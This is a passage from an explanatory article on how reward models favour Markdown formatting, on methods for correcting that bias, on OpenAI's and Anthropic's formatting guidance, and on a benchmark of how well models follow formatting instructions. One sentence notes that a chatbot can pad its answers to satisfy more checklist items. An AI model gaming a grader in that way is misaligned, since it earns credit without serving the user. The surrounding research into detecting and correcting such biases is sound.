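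The December 2025 paper tested a newer correction on data prepared in much the same way, with deliberately biased pairs making up 0.7% of the data for bold and 1.4% for lists. The correction brought both win rates close to 50%, which the paper calls ideal, and preserved more accuracy than deletion. A reward model with no formatting preference doesn't lower a chatbot's score for using a table, but it also doesn't train the chatbot to choose one for a comparison.

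Other researchers correct a finished reward model instead of training a new one. *SteerRM* (2026) generates pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain text. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the features that respond to Markdown, and suppresses them whenever the model scores an answer. This avoids retraining, but the same features might also help the model recognise steps in the right order, so suppressing them could make it worse at judging content.

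*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects scores after training. It measures paragraphs by counting line breaks and bold by counting double asterisks, so a bolded dosage counts the same as a bolded "however".

The usual tests of these methods would also miss an excessive penalty on style. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses two sets of answer pairs in which style conflicts with the right choice. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the correct answer always has the plainer style. In the other set, taken from arena votes, people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as its rival and had at least as much Markdown. A reward model could get every pair right by always choosing the plainer answer in the first set and the shorter answer in the second. To detect overcorrection, researchers would also need pairs in which people chose the more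 structured answer for a good reason.

### Grading against explicit criteria

Developers can also replace the question "which answer is better?" with a list of specific criteria. For the rice answer, the criteria might be that it gives the correct limit, says how soon to cool the rice and puts the limit where the reader will see it first. An answer with **ten days** in bold would fail the first criterion, and an answer with six headings would get no credit for them.

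UltraFeedback, the dataset in which Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases, scores each answer on four criteria, and the answer with the higher average wins. But using several criteria doesn't always remove the bias. ArmoRM also combines several scores, and it still strongly favoured bold text. A judge that favours bold text can give an answer a higher score for helpfulness because it contains bold.

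If none of the criteria concerns layout, a chatbot gains nothing by putting a complicated comparison in a table. If one of them just says "well organised", an AI judge may go back to rewarding headings. A criterion such as "the reader can find the cheapest option without rereading" avoids both problems, but someone has to write it for that request. Long checklists can also encourage longer answers, because a chatbot can satisfy more items by writing more.

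### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's public rules on formatting have become less specific. The first Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, made Markdown and a chatty style the default in interactive chat (OpenAI, 2024). The version of 29 October 2026 "retires most detailed style guidance", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reposts the company's announcements. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI now argues the form of an answer should suit the individual user's language, culture and preferences, with the user's comments and context as evidence of those preferences.

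In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's cuts to "style" guidance extended beyond layout to the sections on loving humanity and being curious. The Spec's remaining guidelines are still weak defaults, which context can override even without an explicit instruction from the user.

Anthropic's published system prompts instead set a general rule to use the minimum formatting that keeps a response clear and readable. The table applies the two companies' general rules to four kinds of request. Its entries are inferences from those rules, not the companies' wording.

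| Request | Anthropic's minimum | OpenAI's focus on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Casual conversation | Plain sentences | Plain sentences, unless the user has shown a taste for more |
| Explanation | Paragraphs, with headings only in a long answer | Paragraphs for one user, a bulleted summary for another who has asked for summaries |
| Instructions | Numbered steps if the order matters | Numbered steps, or prose for a user who has asked for no lists |
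| Comparison | A table if there are several items and attributes | A table, or a recommendation if the user's priorities are known |

The two approaches differ most for a regular user with strong tastes. OpenAI's approach has little information about a new user, so the layout will depend mainly on the model's training. Even a user's history may not help much, since Chen and colleagues couldn't reliably estimate a person's taste for lists from six conversations in the PRISM data. A direct request such as "no bullets, please" is much better evidence of what the user wants.

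OpenAI's product updates show what it has tried to change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) says that a February update made GPT-5.2 Instant more reliable at putting the most important information first in advice and how-to answers. In May, the company announced that GPT-5.5 Instant would give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". On the day of the new Spec, it also made GPT-6 more concise for free and Go users of ChatGPT, according to Releasebot. These notes contain no counts of bullets or words, so they don't show how much the answers changed. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

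Other users complain of too little formatting. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5*, one user couldn't reliably get rich Markdown, even with reminders in the instructions. Another found a prompt that mostly worked but had to repeat it every three to five messages. The thread also quotes a recommended instruction to use Markdown "only where semantically correct", such as for code, lists and tables. These few posts don't show how common the problem was, but they are a reason to test whether models follow users' formatting instructions.

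### When users ask for a different format

For *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on formatting instructions. They first asked each model 910 questions without any such instructions and recorded which of 66 features its answers contained. They then wrote 5,000 prompts, each combining one of the questions with three requirements, such as using headings, avoiding bullets and leaving out the closing offer of more help.

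Some of these requirements match what a model would have done anyway. A ban on bullets, for example, requires a correction only if the model would otherwise have used them to answer the rice question. Gao and colleagues therefore report two kinds of score. Compliance is the share of instructions for which the model met all three requirements. Correction is measured across several instructions about the same question, as the share of cases in which the model made a requested change under every instruction that called for it. The researchers calculated correction for single changes and for sets of two and three.

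| Model | All three requirements met | One change made every time | Three changes made every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82.8% | 80.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 78.6% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1% | 78.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 77.8% | 76.8% | 43.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.8% | 74.3% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.4% | 65.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 30.7% |
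| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 63.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 56.3% | 54.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.8% | 62.0% | 20.6% |

The low figures in the last column partly reflect a strict standard, which requires the model to make every requested change in every instruction. Qwen3.6-27B made a requested change about 84% of the time in any one instruction. If its successes were independent, it would make the same change in both of two instructions 71% of the time, and in all three of three instructions 59% of the time. Its 67.0% for single changes is about what we would expect from a model that usually complies but sometimes fails. Three changes over several instructions give it many more chances to fail.

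Someone who asks for only one change should get better results than these scores suggest. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B met a single requirement 86.8% of the time when the requirement conflicted with the model's usual formatting and 91.3% of the time when it didn't, so its habits lowered the rate by less than five points. The benchmark is also harder than everyday use because Gao and colleagues discarded the instructions that models followed most easily.

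The correction scores are a rough guide for ranking models, because each model's habits give it a different set of changes to make. Two AI judges did the marking and agreed on 87.7% of the 150,000 judgements. The researchers reviewed a sample of the disagreements but none of the agreements, and they didn't check whether changing the format made the content worse.

Better instructions can help. The researchers added a standard prompt telling Qwen3.5-9B to list the requirements, plan the simplest structure that would meet them, leave out anything the user hadn't requested, and check the answer before sending it. Compliance rose from 52.8% to 65.2%, while the average correction score rose less, from 40.3% to 46.1%.

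Every formatting request in ReFormBench came with the question. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover users who read an answer and then ask for it again without bullets, or the forum users whose chatbots stopped following their instructions after a few messages.

### Rice and headphones

A person who asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge needs one number. Under Anthropic's rule, a chatbot would answer "four days" in a single sentence, without a heading or bold, because the number is easy to find there. Under OpenAI's rule, it could also add advice on cooling and reheating for a user who usually wants the details.

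If the person asks how to store the rice, the three steps come in a fixed order, so a numbered list starts to be useful. It helps most if the reader is in the kitchen and looks away from the screen between steps. But three short sentences would also work, and a longer recipe would benefit more from numbering.

A comparison of four products on three attributes involves twelve facts. Suppose the products are headphones, with invented figures:

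| Headphones | Price | Battery life | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £60 | 20 hours | 180 g |
| B | £90 | 35 hours | 250 g |
| C | £120 | 30 hours | 190 g |
| D | £150 | 50 hours | 260 g |

To find the lightest pair that lasts at least 30 hours, a reader can scan the battery column, rule out A, and compare the other three weights. Prose would be slower to search, as with the phone contracts. Bullets wouldn't help much either, because giving each product its own bullet separates the weights the reader wants to compare.

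The table is most useful when the buyer's priorities are unknown. If the buyer has asked for the lightest pair with at least 30 hours of battery life, the best answer is "C, at 190 g", perhaps with the table underneath for checking. If the preference comes from an earlier conversation, the chatbot should say that it is using that preference. According to Infobae, the Model Spec has a similar example about job offers, in which the model may use priorities the user mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows them and lets the user correct them.

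Some information fits badly in a table. If product C is light because its case is fragile, and that matters only to someone who travels, it takes a sentence to explain this.
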